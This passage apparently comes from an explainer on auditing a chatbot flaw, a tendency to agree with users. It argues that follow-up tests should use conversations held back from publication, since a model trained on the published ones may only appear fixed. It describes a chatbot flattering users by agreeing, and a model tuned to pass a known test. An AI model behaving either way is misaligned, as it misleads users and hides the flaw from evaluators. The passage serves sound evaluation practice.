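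Later tests need to use the conversations the finder set aside, because the developer may train the next model on the published ones. If the chatbot agrees in 12% of the published conversations on day 0 and 2% on day 90, the developer may have fixed the flaw or only trained the model to pass that test. If it still agrees in about 12% of the unpublished conversations, users still need the warning.
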